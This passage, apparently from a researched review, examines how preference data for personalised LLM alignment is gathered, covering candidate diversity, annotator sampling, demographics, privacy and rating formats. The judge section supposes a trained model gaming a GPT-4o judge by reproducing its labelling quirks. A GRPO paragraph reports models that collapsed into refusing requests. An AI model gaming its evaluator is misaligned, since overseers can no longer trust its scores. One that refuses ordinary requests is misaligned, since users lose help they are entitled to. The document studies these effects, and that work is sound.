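The prompt does more than its name describes. If a model gives a traditional answer with probability $q$, the chance that four independent draws include at least one is $1-(1-q)^4$, so coverage of 15% corresponds to a $q$ of about 4%. Spreading the traditional answers out so that no set has two could raise this chance to at most $4q$, which is never more than 1.46 times the chance with independent draws. Coverage would then rise from 15% to at most 22%, and from 30% to at most 44%. The measured figures are 60% and 53%, so the instruction must also have made traditional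 answers more common overall.

The alternative is to draw many more answers and keep the ones that differ. If 4% of answers were traditional, it would take at least 23 independent draws to have a 60% chance of getting one, and someone would still have to pick it out from the rest.

### Training on three versions of PRISM

To see whether varied candidates help a model learn, Zhang, Milli and colleagues took the opening prompts from PRISM, with 5,463 for training and 608 for testing. They prepared three sets of candidate responses:

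- independent draws from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct
- PRISM's original responses, drawn independently from 21 models
- negatively correlated responses from the same Llama model

A GPT-4o judge, used in place of the annotator, then compared the candidates in pairs for each of the four values, and the researchers marked the highest-ranked one as chosen. They used these labels in four ways. Prompt steering shows the model ten chosen answers as examples, without training it. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the chosen answers. The other two methods start from the fine-tuned model and apply either DPO or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores several new answers to a prompt against one another.

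The researchers tried each method on two sizes of Llama. The same judge compared the adapted model's answers with the original model's. A win rate of 50% means no change in the intended direction. The table gives the range across both sizes and the three methods that involve training.

| Target value | One model, independent draws | 21 models, independent draws | One model, negatively correlated |
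|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 49–53% | 50–53% | 55–70% |
| Traditional | 49–62% | 53–59% | 70–83% |
| Self-expression | 43–68% | 50–63% | 64–96% |
| Survival | 47–58% | 60–65% | 74–88% |

The researchers summarise this as a jump from near chance to around 70–90%, which is about right for traditional and survival values. The gain is much smaller for secular-rational values, probably because the original models already lean that way. Training on PRISM's own responses did have some effect for survival values, with win rates of 60–65%.

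The new candidates gave the highest win rate in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model size, counting prompt steering. The exception was steering the smaller model towards survival values, where the win rate was 43% with the new candidates and 49% with PRISM's originals.

Some of the GRPO runs favour the new candidates because the penalty that holds a model close to its starting point was often at least four times stronger for the independently drawn responses. With a weaker penalty, the models trained on those responses collapsed into refusing requests or answering "no". A stronger penalty also keeps the win rate closer to 50%. But the gap remains where the penalties were equal. For example, for traditional values in the smaller model, GRPO reached a win rate of 83% with the new candidates and 51% with independent draws from the same Llama model. Supervised fine-tuning, which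 has no such penalty, shows the same pattern.

### What the GPT-4o judge leaves untested

Because GPT-4o both labelled the candidates and scored the results, a trained model could score well by reproducing GPT-4o's mistakes. For example, if GPT-4o labelled every response that mentioned a grandmother as expressing traditional values, the model could score well by mentioning grandmothers. On 120 comparisons that the researchers labelled by hand, GPT-4o scored 86% for the traditional dimension and 78% for the survival dimension.

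Zhang, Milli and colleagues reply that using the same judge throughout isolates the effect of the candidates, and this is convincing for their negative result. The judge applied a single criterion far more consistently than a crowd of annotators would. If the model still couldn't learn that criterion from independently drawn responses, the responses must have varied too little.

The positive result is weaker, as the researchers acknowledge. It shows that a model can learn a preference from varied candidates when the labels express that preference clearly. A person choosing a reply about grief may also care about its length, its warmth and whether it asks a question, and may not choose the same way twice. The researchers also trained a separate model for each value, so they didn't test whether one model can learn what different users want.

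*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from real annotators. It used their choices in Community Alignment to estimate how much each person prefers paragraphs to bulleted lists. With 16 conversations per person, adjusting for this one preference improved a standard measure of how well a model predicts their other choices by 1.1%. The gain is small but real, though it concerns formatting rather than values.

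*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla et al., 2026) trained models on Community Alignment and compared them with national profiles from GLOBE, a separate study of managers in 62 societies. Training on the Indian data brought the model moderately closer to India's profile, while training on the Brazilian data did not help. The test covers values and uses human labels, but it measures closeness to a national average, whereas the five-country survey found the disagreement within countries. A model could therefore learn a great deal about individual Brazilians without moving towards the Brazilian average.

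### Caricatures and irrelevant values

Asking a model for diverse values can produce answers that no user would want. In reply to the message about procrastination, one of Llama's answers began "As someone who values productivity, I have to ask". An annotator who rejects that answer may dislike only the awkward opening and still like being told to get back to work. Community Alignment bans such openings, but an answer can still exaggerate a position without announcing it. Including a default response in the first turn at least gives annotators an alternative when every slanted answer is poor.

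The instruction can also bring in values that have nothing to do with the request. Movva and colleagues trained a small neural network to find recurring differences between paired responses, and had a language model describe each one. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's chance of being chosen by 34 percentage points. After reading the examples, the researchers thought this was probably because sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to penalise any mention of the environment, even when someone asks how to cut their carbon emissions.

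Differences in length or quality cause a similar problem. If the religious reply to a grieving user is three warm sentences and the secular reply is one curt line, choosing the first reveals little about whether the user prefers a religious reply. Movva and colleagues adjust for word count in their analysis. A developer can also generate both kinds of reply in short and long versions, so that length and values don't always go together.

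Agreement with the annotator seems to be at most a minor confound in Community Alignment. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that, in the English data, the chosen response agreed with the annotator more than a rejected one did in 16.5% of comparisons, less in 15.7%, and equally in the rest.

The designer's choice of dimension also limits what developers can learn from the data. Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's responses differ mainly in style, tone and whether they engage with the question, while Community Alignment's differ more in topic and content. Both projects gave annotators the same instruction to talk about their values, so the difference probably comes from how the developers generated the responses. Even so, Community Alignment's annotators differed most over whether they preferred paragraphs or lists. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% prefer paragraphs,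 against the general trend. A developer interested in such everyday preferences should ask for candidates that differ in format and length as well as in values.

Movva and colleagues' method for finding how responses differ needs only the responses, so a developer can run it on a trial batch before paying for any labels. If the batch contains no religious answers, or if replies about wedding toasts mention sustainability, the developer can still change the prompt.

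### More recent ways to get contrast

More elaborate prompts may not add much. Verbalized sampling, for example, asks a model for several answers along with the probability of each, but *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that simply asking for all the answers in one prompt did about as well, or better. Its tests counted how many of a question's possible answers a model could produce, so they don't show which prompt brings out more differences in values.

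Changing the model is another option. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restores some layers of a finished chatbot to their state before preference training and other late-stage tuning. This made its answers to open-ended questions more varied while keeping precision high, and it also worked when combined with verbalized sampling. However, it requires access to the model's weights, which rules out most commercial models.

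A more formal version of negatively correlated sampling draws a large pool of answers and selects a set that differ from each other. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) tested one such method on school mathematics problems, choosing 10 answers from each pool of 100. The number of distinct final answers per set rose from 1.54 with ordinary sampling to 1.70, but the share of correct answers fell from 68% to 57%. Most unusual answers in mathematics are wrong, so the loss of quality may be smaller for a question about grief. In the same comparison, stochastic beam search produced 2.91 distinct answers per set with 67% correct, so more variety doesn't always reduce accuracy that much.

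Other projects use responses that people have written. *CommunityBench* (2026) takes its answer options, about four per question, from comments in 6,919 Reddit communities. This avoids relying on a model's idea of what a religious or traditional person would say, but the comments reflect Reddit users' habits. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users favour informal answers and jokes, which annotators in HH and PRISM tend to dislike.

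Agarwal and colleagues built PLURAL from the survey answers of 2,000 people in 20 countries. For each person, language models wrote everyday scenarios, each with one response that fit the person's answers and a plausible one that took a contrasting position. Nobody chose between the responses, so the method assumes that someone's answers about family or work predict what they want from a chatbot. The five-country survey gives some reason to doubt this, since dimensions that separate countries in the World Values Survey did not separate them on everyday requests.

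In a blind test, Indian evaluators picked the PLURAL-trained model's answer over the Community Alignment model's 62% of the time, compared with 52% in Brazil, which is close to chance. Evaluators judged which answer was more typical of values in their country, so a stereotyped answer could have an advantage. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the line between representing a country and stereotyping it is unclear.

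Annotators can also supply missing answers. In the small study that preceded the five-country survey, participants who liked none of the prepared responses could describe the one they wanted. For example, a grieving user who had seen only secular replies could have asked for a prayer, which a developer could then include in the next round of candidates.

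## Recruiting annotators and recording who they are

A grieving user may want a religious reply, but a preference dataset will record that preference only if some annotators would choose such a reply when offered one. Xu and colleagues compare building a preference dataset to running a survey and recommend similar precautions: developers should decide which population the model is for, set quotas for the groups within it, recruit through more than one channel, and record enough about each annotator to correct imbalances later.

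### Four ways to choose a sample

The cheapest option is a convenience pool, which takes whoever is easy to reach. One example is the volunteers who wrote and rated the open dataset OpenAssistant. Kirk and colleagues note that the 270 contributors who answered a survey were 89% male, with a median age of 26. Paid pools can be narrow too. All 28 HH workers who gave demographic details lived in the United States, and none was 55 or older. Such a pool may be skilled and quick, but there is little reason to expect its preferences to match those of the model's users.

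A quota-balanced sample sets aside places for each group, often in equal numbers. For DICES-350, a dataset of safety ratings, about 120 people from a US sample balanced by gender, ethnicity and age rated each conversation. Equal quotas make groups easy to compare, but a plain average over the sample gives a group that is small in the population as much weight as a large one.

In a census-matched sample, the quotas follow each group's share of the population, as in YouGov's samples for the five-country survey. The unweighted average then estimates the population's average, but the sample includes few people from small groups. To oversample a small group, the developer recruits more of its members than its share of the population would give, then gives their answers less weight when estimating anything about the whole population.

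Quotas control only the traits they are set for, and whoever signs up first fills the places. A 70-year-old who earns money on a crowdwork site is probably more comfortable with computers than most 70-year-olds, and an age quota won't correct for that.

### What oversampling does to precision

Suppose a religious minority makes up 2% of the population. A census-matched sample of 300 people will contain about six of its members. If three of them prefer one response and three prefer the other, the margin of error is about 40 percentage points, so the true share of the minority who prefer the first response could be anywhere from about 10% to 90%. Getting 100 members would take a census-matched sample of 5,000.

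The table shows what happens if the developer keeps the sample at 300 but gives the minority more of the places. The margins of error are in percentage points at the 95% confidence level, assuming random sampling and evenly split opinion.

| Minority members + others | Margin for the minority | Margin for the whole population | Census-matched sample with the same overall precision |
|---|---|---|---|
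| 6 + 294 | ±40 | ±5.7 | 300 |
| 50 + 250 | ±14 | ±6.1 | 260 |
| 100 + 200 | ±10 | ±6.8 | 208 |

In the bottom row, the minority makes up a third of the sample. To restore the true proportions, the overall average counts each minority member as 0.06 of a person and everyone else as 1.47. These unequal weights make the average somewhat less precise, but the loss is small compared with what the developer learns about the minority.

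The weights are for population estimates. If a developer also applied them when training a single reward model, the 100 members would again have the influence of only six people. A personalised model should learn from each of them at full weight.

Reweighting helps much less when a group has too few people. If only two of the expected six members take part, counting each of them three times restores the group's share, but the estimate of its preferences is still based on two people.

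### Who took part in PRISM and Community Alignment

Kirk and colleagues recruited PRISM's 1,500 participants through Prolific, an online platform for paid research studies. They paid £9 an hour in every country, and the task took 70 minutes on average. Participants had to be fluent in English and, according to their Prolific profiles, live in the country where they were born. The survey later showed that 12% lived elsewhere, but the researchers kept them in the study.

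Recruitment ran through 33 studies on Prolific. The US and UK studies used samples that Prolific matches to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. The other 31 divided participant places among the world's regions, with at most 100 per country, and balanced the genders where there were enough people. The cap mattered because Prolific's workers are unevenly distributed across countries. For example, all 6,584 eligible workers in Africa were in South Africa.

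But a cap doesn't help recruit people who aren't on the platform. PRISM has 64 participants born in New Zealand and 63 in Chile, compared with nine in India and four in China. About 42% were born in the United States or the United Kingdom, 65% are white and 59% have a university degree. Of the 1,500 participants, only 31 are Muslim and five are Hindu.

The census-matched samples also departed from their targets. Each country had 300 places, but cyberattacks on the study's website interrupted some participants, and Prolific had filled their places by the time they returned. This raised the totals to 386 participants in the United States and 341 in the United Kingdom. Prolific also gives a group's places to other groups if they fill slowly, as those for people over 65 can. It matches age, gender and ethnicity to the census separately, not in combination. The US sample ended up with too many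 white, middle-aged people.

To correct this, Kirk and colleagues aimed to redraw 300 people from each sample in census proportions. Some demographic combinations, such as Asian women aged 45 to 54, had nobody to draw, and others had a target of less than one person. The corrected samples contain 230 people in the United States and 243 in the United Kingdom, and some groups' shares still differ from the census by about 7 percentage points.

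For Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues balanced the samples in all five countries by age, gender and ethnicity. PRISM covers far more countries, but 99% of its text is in English. Community Alignment is multilingual, so it can include Italians and Brazilians who speak no English and could not have joined PRISM. It also has many more annotators in India than PRISM does. However, its annotators are separate from the 15,000 people in YouGov's nationally representative survey, and the two groups' opinions may not divide in the same proportions.

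### What to ask annotators about themselves

PRISM's survey asked participants the usual demographic questions, as well as how much they had used language models. Participants described their values in a few sentences and wrote instructions for how a chatbot should behave. They also used sliders to show how much they agreed that various qualities were important in a chatbot.

Participants differed much more on some of these questions than on others. Nearly everyone wanted a chatbot's answers to be factual, fluent and helpful, with average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. The average was only 54 for whether a chatbot should reflect the participant's own values, and scores varied widely. A developer with room for only a few questions should choose ones on which people differ.

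People's stated preferences may still be a poor guide to their choices. After each conversation, participants rated how much the same qualities had mattered in choosing their favourite response, and these ratings were only weakly correlated with their survey answers. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the topic of conversation, the available models or the task design could explain this.

Participants described their ethnicity and religion in their own words, because no fixed list works in every country. They gave 264 different answers for ethnicity and 137 for religion. GPT-4 Turbo sorted these into broader groups, and two of the researchers checked the results. Its errors included classifying "american" as white. The dataset includes both the original answers and the groups, so other researchers can regroup the answers.

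### When a small group chooses for everyone

Kirk and colleagues also used the US and UK samples to test how much it matters who gives the feedback. Instead of training a new model for each group, they let a group choose one of PRISM's 21 existing models for everybody:

1. They drew a group at random. Some groups had 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the whole national sample. Others had 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 or over.
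2. Everyone received the model that the group rated highest.
3. The researchers measured how well this model suited the whole sample, and separately how well it suited people who were not men, not white or under 45. They used its average rating and how often people chose it when it was one of the models on offer.
4. They repeated this with many random groups of each kind.

Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that other people liked less. In the United States, groups of 100 men chose worse models for the population than groups of 100 drawn from everyone.

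Groups of 100 white people, however, chose slightly better models for the US population as a whole than mixed groups did, but worse ones for people who were not white. Kirk and colleagues plot this loss but do not quantify it. An average can easily hide such a loss. Suppose 80% of people rate a model 72 and the other 20% rate it 60, for an average of 69.6. If the majority rates a second model 69 and the minority rates it 68, its average is lower, at 68.8, even though the minority rates it 8 points higher than the first.

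Better sampling also can't make one model suit everyone. In the US sample, people chose even the most popular model at most 45% of the time when they saw it, though that is well above the 25% expected from choosing at random among four models.

Because PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, the experiment cannot show whether the groups wanted different answers or just asked about different things. The samples are also small, so some differences may be due to chance.

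The same caution applies to PRISM's regional rankings. One model, mistral-7b, ranked seven places higher among African participants than overall, and a small Llama model ranked seven places lower among Asian participants. But PRISM has only 118 participants born in Africa and 60 born in Asia. Kirk and colleagues found that rankings of the top ten models were very unstable even across random samples of 100 participants.

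### Group differences when everyone rates the same responses

The study by Ali and colleagues avoids this problem by using one pool of responses for all participants. The team recruited 1,095 people through Prolific, about half in the United States and half in Germany. A model answered gender-related prompts either without further instructions or from one of four perspectives, such as that of a Republican voter or an empathetic person. The researchers selected 1,761 responses and translated them into German.

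Each participant rated five responses for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings. The team wanted a balanced sample, but 68% of participants were white and only 4% were over 60. About 54% placed themselves on the liberal side and 19% on the conservative side.

Ali and colleagues estimated the effect of each trait while holding the others constant. They report that men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. This figure is a difference in odds, so it sounds larger than it is. If 50% of women agree that a response is toxic, 18% lower odds means that about 45% of men agree. The table converts all the significant differences in the same way.

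| Group | Compared with | Quality | Odds ratio | Share who agree, if 50% of the comparison group do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxic | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men | Women | Stereotypically biased | 0.79 | 44% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitive | 1.28 | 56% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotionally aware | 1.27 | 56% |
| Black participants | White participants | Sensitive | 1.58 | 61% |
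| Black participants | White participants | Emotionally aware | 1.44 | 59% |
| Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | Helpful | 0.59 | 37% |

These seven differences came from 70 tests, and chance alone would produce three or four significant results. The two political differences are among the least certain. The evidence is stronger for the differences between Black and white participants, for men on bias, and for people in their fifties on helpfulness. Americans and Germans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

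### Models trained on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train separate models on the ratings of different groups, with the same amount of data from each. They repeated this with seven starting models and had GPT-4o-mini score the responses for toxicity, from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness, as pass or fail.

Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. A difference of 0.049 means about five more responses in every hundred passed. The toxicity difference is also modest, at about a seventh of the 0.242 reduction from training on everyone's ratings.

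The group that supplies the ratings affects the model. Ali and colleagues describe the higher scores for emotional awareness as improvements, but that holds only if GPT-4o-mini's scores are a good measure of emotional awareness. Black participants rated the original responses as more emotionally aware than white participants did, yet GPT-4o-mini gave lower scores to the models trained on Black participants' ratings. Black participants may have applied a looser standard, or recognised something that GPT-4o-mini's scores did not capture. The researchers would have had to ask Black participants to judge the new models to find out whether the training had served them.

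### Whether demographics can replace individual preferences

The differences in the table are too small to predict much about an individual. If 50% of white participants and 59% of Black participants would call a response emotionally aware, a model can do no better than guess "yes" for both groups. Ethnicity would improve the guess only for responses on which the two groups' majorities disagreed. There may be such responses, since the table gives only average differences. A group that rates every response more generously may still prefer the same ones as other groups.

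People within each group disagreed a great deal about toxicity. Ali and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if people always agree and 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance. It was 0.38 among both women and men, 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, and 0.35 among white and 0.44 among Black participants. An alpha of 0.38 among women means that their ratings of the same response differ 62% as much as ratings picked at random from all the women's ratings. A model given only someone's gender can't account for any of the disagreement among women or among men.

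These figures do not prove that every person has stable tastes of their own, because carelessness and different ideas of what "strongly agree" means also lower alpha. The figure for Black participants is also uncertain, because there were only 138 of them and each rated five responses. If the researchers assigned responses at random, no more than about 100 responses would have had two Black raters to compare.

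Combining traits might help, since young conservative women may have more in common with each other than women in general do. But each added trait makes the groups smaller, so a developer soon has to estimate the preferences of a group with one member. Nationality doesn't look like a good substitute either, because the five-country survey found a very similar spread of preferences in every country.

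The alternative is to predict a person's choices from their earlier ones. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets in which different people had rated the same texts. They hid some of the ratings and had the algorithms predict them from the rest. They left out demographics because of concerns about using them to predict people's behaviour.

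The algorithms made larger errors on people who disagreed more often with other annotators, while the number of ratings a person had contributed made no significant difference. Some of the extra error may be unavoidable, because careless annotators disagree with others and are also hard to predict. But the pattern suggests that people with unusual views, who have the most to gain from a personalised model, may get the least accurate one. If the method works by finding similar annotators, recruiting a single person with a rare preference is probably not enough, which is another reason to oversample such people.

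Lowmanstone and colleagues did not compare past choices with demographic profiles. A developer could do so with either PRISM or Community Alignment, since each contains both for the same people. The developer would hide each person's last few choices and predict them from demographics alone, from earlier choices alone, and from both.

Annotators' demographics are worth recording even if past choices predict preferences better. Developers can use demographics to check whether a sample has missed a group or a finished model serves one badly, and to estimate what a new user with no history might prefer.

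### Consent, privacy and what laboratories disclose

Records that link one person's choices are harder to anonymise than separate comparisons. PRISM participants agreed to the public release of their data under an ID number instead of a name. They could decline to answer any demographic question and had 14 days to withdraw their data. Software flagged 167 of the participants' texts as possibly containing details such as phone numbers and email addresses, but the researchers checked them by hand and found no personal information. The terms of use forbid attempts to identify anyone.

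A few ordinary facts can identify someone even without a name. PRISM's six age bands, two most common genders and eight levels of education give 96 possible combinations, and only 63 participants were born in Chile. Many of them are probably the only Chilean-born participant with their combination. In Iceland, Kirk and colleagues recruited one person from a pool of 11 eligible workers. The conversations add sensitive details, including views on abortion and accounts of disputes at work. The researchers acknowledge that the risk of re-identification remains and offer to remove a person's data on request, but they can't delete copies that other people have already downloaded.

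A developer can reduce the risk by grouping small countries together, using wider age bands and sharing personal descriptions only with approved researchers. If demographics predict individual choices as poorly as the study of US and German participants suggests, removing some of this detail will barely affect personalisation. The developer has to keep the ID number, because personalisation depends on it.

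Developers of commercial models usually publish much less. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Chalkidis, which found that after 2022 the developers of major models almost entirely stopped reporting their annotators' backgrounds and training. Privacy is a good reason to withhold individual records, but a company can still report how it recruited its annotators, what it told them to do and roughly how many came from each country and age group.

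## What the annotator is asked to record

Suppose a chatbot user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", and two annotators, Ana and Ben, see the same three responses. Response A offers a prayer, B offers secular comfort, and C lists counselling services. Both annotators like A best and C least, but Ana would be almost as happy with B, while Ben thinks B is barely better than C. The table shows what the dataset would contain under seven formats.

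| Format | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | A | A |
| Choice with a tie option | A and B tie | A |
| Ranking | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Five-point rating | A 5, B 5, C 1 | A 3, B 2, C 1 |
| Slider from 1 to 100 | A 90, B 85, C 20 | A 60, B 25, C 20 |
| Acceptable or not | A and B | A |
| Written reason | "A and B are both kind" | "Only A mentions God" |

The forced choice and the ranking each produce identical records for Ana and Ben, even though a chatbot could safely give Ana either A or B, while Ben needs A. The forced choice also omits the order of B and C, and if Ana had no preference between A and B, it would record her arbitrary pick as a preference.

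A tie option means Ana doesn't have to pick at random, but it doesn't show whether she likes both responses or dislikes both. Separate acceptability judgements do show this, but not which of two acceptable responses she would rather have. The five-point rating doesn't show that either, because her 90 and 85 both become a 5. The slider keeps the order and the size of the gaps, though it requires more precision than people may have. Only the written reason shows whether Ben chose A because he wanted a religious reply or just a shorter one.

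Xu and colleagues recommend collecting several kinds of feedback. They argue that comparisons favour assertive responses and hide differences that ratings preserve, and they cite a study in which reward models trained on a mixture did better than those trained on a single kind. But every extra question takes time that the annotator could spend on another prompt.

### PRISM's slider

Kirk and colleagues gave PRISM's participants a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that people would not anchor on scores they had given earlier. The researchers preferred scores to a ranking partly because scores can be converted into a ranking but not the reverse.

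Participants used much of the scale. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), a re-analysis of PRISM, reports a median gap of 52 points between the highest and lowest scores for the same opening prompt. Small gaps are less meaningful, because in the few cases where someone rated the same response to the same prompt twice, the two scores differed by 5.8 points on average. Kirk and colleagues suggest treating scores within 5 to 10 points of each other as ties, which would make Ana's 90 and 85 a tie.

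The model that a participant scored highest then handled the rest of the conversation. The researchers acknowledge that someone might therefore have scored an offensive model highly because it would be more fun to talk to. A developer could avoid this by choosing the model for the next turn at random.

The team later thought it might have been better to ask for rankings instead of scores, or for both. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked for both in the follow-up study, *PRISM-X*, which brought back 530 participants after two years to talk to four models. The participants chose a favourite opening response, then ranked the four conversations, scored them on sliders and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each model.

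### Why two scores of 70 can mean different things

Suppose Carla's scores average 80 and Dev's average 40. A score of 70 then signals mild disappointment from Carla but high praise from Dev. The usual correction subtracts each person's average from their score and divides the result by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely their scores vary. If the standard deviations are 10 for Carla and 15 for Dev, Carla's 70 becomes −1 and Dev's becomes +2.

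This is the right correction if Dev is just a harsh marker. But if every model serves Dev badly, for example by misunderstanding questions about Dev's religion, the correction makes Dev look the same as a well-served user. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues describe both possibilities and conclude that they can't tell them apart using PRISM's data. PRISM's models ranked in the same order on raw and corrected scores, but a ranking averages over many people, so it could stay the same even if the correction hid a few people's real dissatisfaction.

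The problem is smaller for personalised training on comparisons, which compares Dev's scores only with each other, so a habit of marking everything 40 points lower cancels out. It doesn't cancel out when a developer averages scores across people or asks which group a model serves worst. A partial remedy is to have everyone rate a few of the same simple responses, such as a correct answer naming the capital of France. If Dev marks even that answer low, harsh marking is the more likely explanation for Dev's low scores.

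Answers in other formats are also hard to compare between people. One person may call a tolerable response acceptable, while another may accept only a good one. Willingness to pay at least uses a common unit, but £5 a week means more to someone on a low income, and participants in PRISM-X did not have to pay.

### How many points a scale needs

Ali and colleagues tested whether a finer rating scale produces a better model. They took their participants' five-point toxicity ratings and made a three-point version by merging "agree" with "strongly agree" and "disagree" with "strongly disagree". For a two-point version, they also dropped every neutral answer. They then trained models on each version and scored the models' toxicity from 0 to 1, as in the comparisons between demographic groups.

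| Scale | Fall in toxicity | Pairs of ratings that differ, if people used all five points equally |
|---|---|---|
| Five points | 0.242 | 80% |
| Three points | 0.225 | 64% |
| Two points, neutral dropped | 0.198 | 32% |

Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 22% more than training on two-point ratings. But the coarser scales probably also left less training data. DPO learns from pairs in which one response is rated higher than the other, and a pair rated "agree" and "strongly agree" becomes a tie once those two answers are merged. Dropping the neutral answers removes more pairs.

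The last column of the table shows how large this effect could be. If people used all five points equally, the two-point version would have only 40% as many usable pairs as the five-point version, yet it achieved 82% of that version's reduction in toxicity. The finer scale may have done better because it kept more pairs, rather than because the strength of each rating was useful in itself. The researchers could have separated these explanations by cutting the five-point data down to the same number of pairs.

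The participants also never used the shorter scales. Someone who can only answer yes or no has to choose one for a borderline response they might otherwise have marked neutral. Ali and colleagues recognise this and recommend collecting ratings on each scale directly.

The more serious limit for personalisation is that the experiment measured average toxicity, so it doesn't show whether a finer scale helps a model learn that two people want different things. The experiment also didn't compare ratings with choices between responses. On that question, the researchers cite a 2018 machine translation study by Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, in which reward models learned more easily from five-point ratings than from comparisons.

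### Letting people accept several answers

In their Malaysian study, Chua and colleagues asked participants to judge each response separately. They argue that a forced choice can make participants appear to agree, because it always produces a winner. The twenty participants marked responses as acceptable or not and gave a short reason each time. Each of the 107 prompts had three responses and three participants.

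On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more of the three participants. Keeping only the most widely accepted response would discard the others. The researchers link this pattern to Malaysia's mix of cultural, regional and historical perspectives.

The 79% figure is not evidence of that, however, because people accepted most of what they saw. Of the 963 judgements, 625 were acceptances, a rate of $p = 0.649$. Suppose that each person accepted each response with this probability, regardless of who they were or what the response said. The chance that at least two of three people accept a given response would be

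$$q = 3p^2 - 2p^3 \approx 0.717$$

and the chance that at least two of the three responses reach a majority would be $3q^2 - 2q^3$, or about 80%.

| Responses with majority acceptance | Prompts in the study | Prompts expected from independent acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| Two or three | 85 | 86 |
| One | 21 | 18 |
| None | 1 | 2 |

The 79% figure is very close to what would appear if the acceptances had nothing to do with culture. This doesn't prove that participants answered at random, and some of their reasons are thoughtful. For example, when a prompt concerned the use of Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted a response with practical advice, and two also accepted one about the tension between national identity and business norms.

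The researchers checked whether some participants were simply accepting everything, and found no link between how many responses a person accepted and how often those responses had majority support (a correlation of −0.09). However, there would also be no link if participants accepted responses independently of one another. A response accepted by one person would then have an 88% chance of being accepted by at least one of the other two, however many responses the first person accepted.

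The evidence would be stronger if people from the same background accepted the same kinds of response across many prompts. For instance, participants from Sabah might accept 1963 as the date of independence more often than others. This study could hardly have detected such a pattern because it had only 20 participants, assigned them to prompts at random, and had only one person in some demographic groups. The researchers did not use background to predict anyone's judgements.

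The instructions also mixed two questions: whether a response was acceptable "to you", and then whether it was acceptable as a reply "in the Malaysian context". Someone could dislike a response personally and still think it suitable for Malaysia.

The study does show that people often accept more than one answer. In 225 of the 321 cases where one person judged three responses, that person accepted at least two. Forcing people to choose between two of these responses could therefore make their preferences appear to conflict, even if everyone would have been content with either.

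Acceptability ratings are a poor replacement for a choice, though. Participants accepted all three responses in 85 cases and rejected all three in 6, so 28% of the cases contain no comparison for a model to learn from. A developer could ask for a favourite first and then which of the other responses would also have been fine. That would record both what Ana and Ben share and where they differ.

### What people say they want

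Developers can also ask people directly what they care about. In PRISM, though, people's survey answers poorly predicted which qualities they later said had mattered in their choices. After each conversation, participants also rated their favourite opening response on the same seven qualities.

These performance ratings were also only weakly related to the survey, but they correlated strongly with how much people said each quality had mattered, except for safety. One likely reason is that a response can be perfectly safe without being safer than the others. In Chen and colleagues' figures, chosen responses scored an average of 85 out of 100 for safety, but safety scored only 72 as a reason for choosing them.

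Chen and colleagues then used 29,347 scores from 1,396 participants to test whether people gave higher scores to responses with the qualities they had called important in the survey. When the researchers measured a quality with a feature computed from the text, people who considered it important did not give higher scores to responses that had more of it. But those people did favour responses from models that other participants had rated highly for that quality.

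People may still have some idea of what they want, despite the weak link. Someone who asks for "factual" answers may reward an answer that seems factual, a quality that is hard to measure by counting words. However, the second measure is broad because it describes a model's general reputation, not the particular response the person read.

The survey also left out some of what people rewarded. Length, formatting and refusals were at least as strongly associated with scores as the text features meant to represent the seven qualities. A developer who asks only about creativity and factuality won't learn who prefers short answers or dislikes lists.

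### Written reasons

A written reason can show which difference between two responses mattered to the annotator. In Community Alignment, 44% of comparisons come with a reason. One annotator, for example, chose a response about child development for its "measured advice". In PRISM, participants give feedback on whole conversations, and one complained that the model had not asked any questions.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues expect reasons tied to a single comparison to be more useful in training, and point to a method that adds such explanations to DPO. Human reviewers audited the reasons as part of the project's quality checks. Reviewers can catch an empty or irrelevant explanation, but they can't confirm that the stated reason drove the choice. Chen and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people can explain choices they never made.

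Still, some written feedback matches behaviour. Chen and colleagues searched PRISM's feedback for requests for shorter or longer answers. Participants who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their scores, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. This held even when the request came from an earlier conversation. Their survey priorities did not predict this weight.

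Personal information has so far done little to improve predictions. It raised accuracy on choices held back from the model by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what participants liked in general raised it by 1.11 points.

PRISM may understate how much reasons help predict an annotator's choices. Participants differed consistently in how much they valued length, but a median of six conversations each was too few to estimate each person's preference well. PRISM's 50-word limit also left less variation in length to predict from. Community Alignment would allow a better test because it has longer histories and reasons for individual comparisons. A developer could predict an annotator's later choices from their earlier choices alone, then add the written reasons and see whether accuracy improves.

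### Interviews about a person's criteria

An interviewer, who may be a human or a model, can ask follow-up questions, which a survey with fixed questions doesn't allow. If an annotator says "keep it short", the interviewer can ask whether that also applies to an explanation of a medical diagnosis. The interviewer then writes down the annotator's criteria and asks the annotator to correct them.

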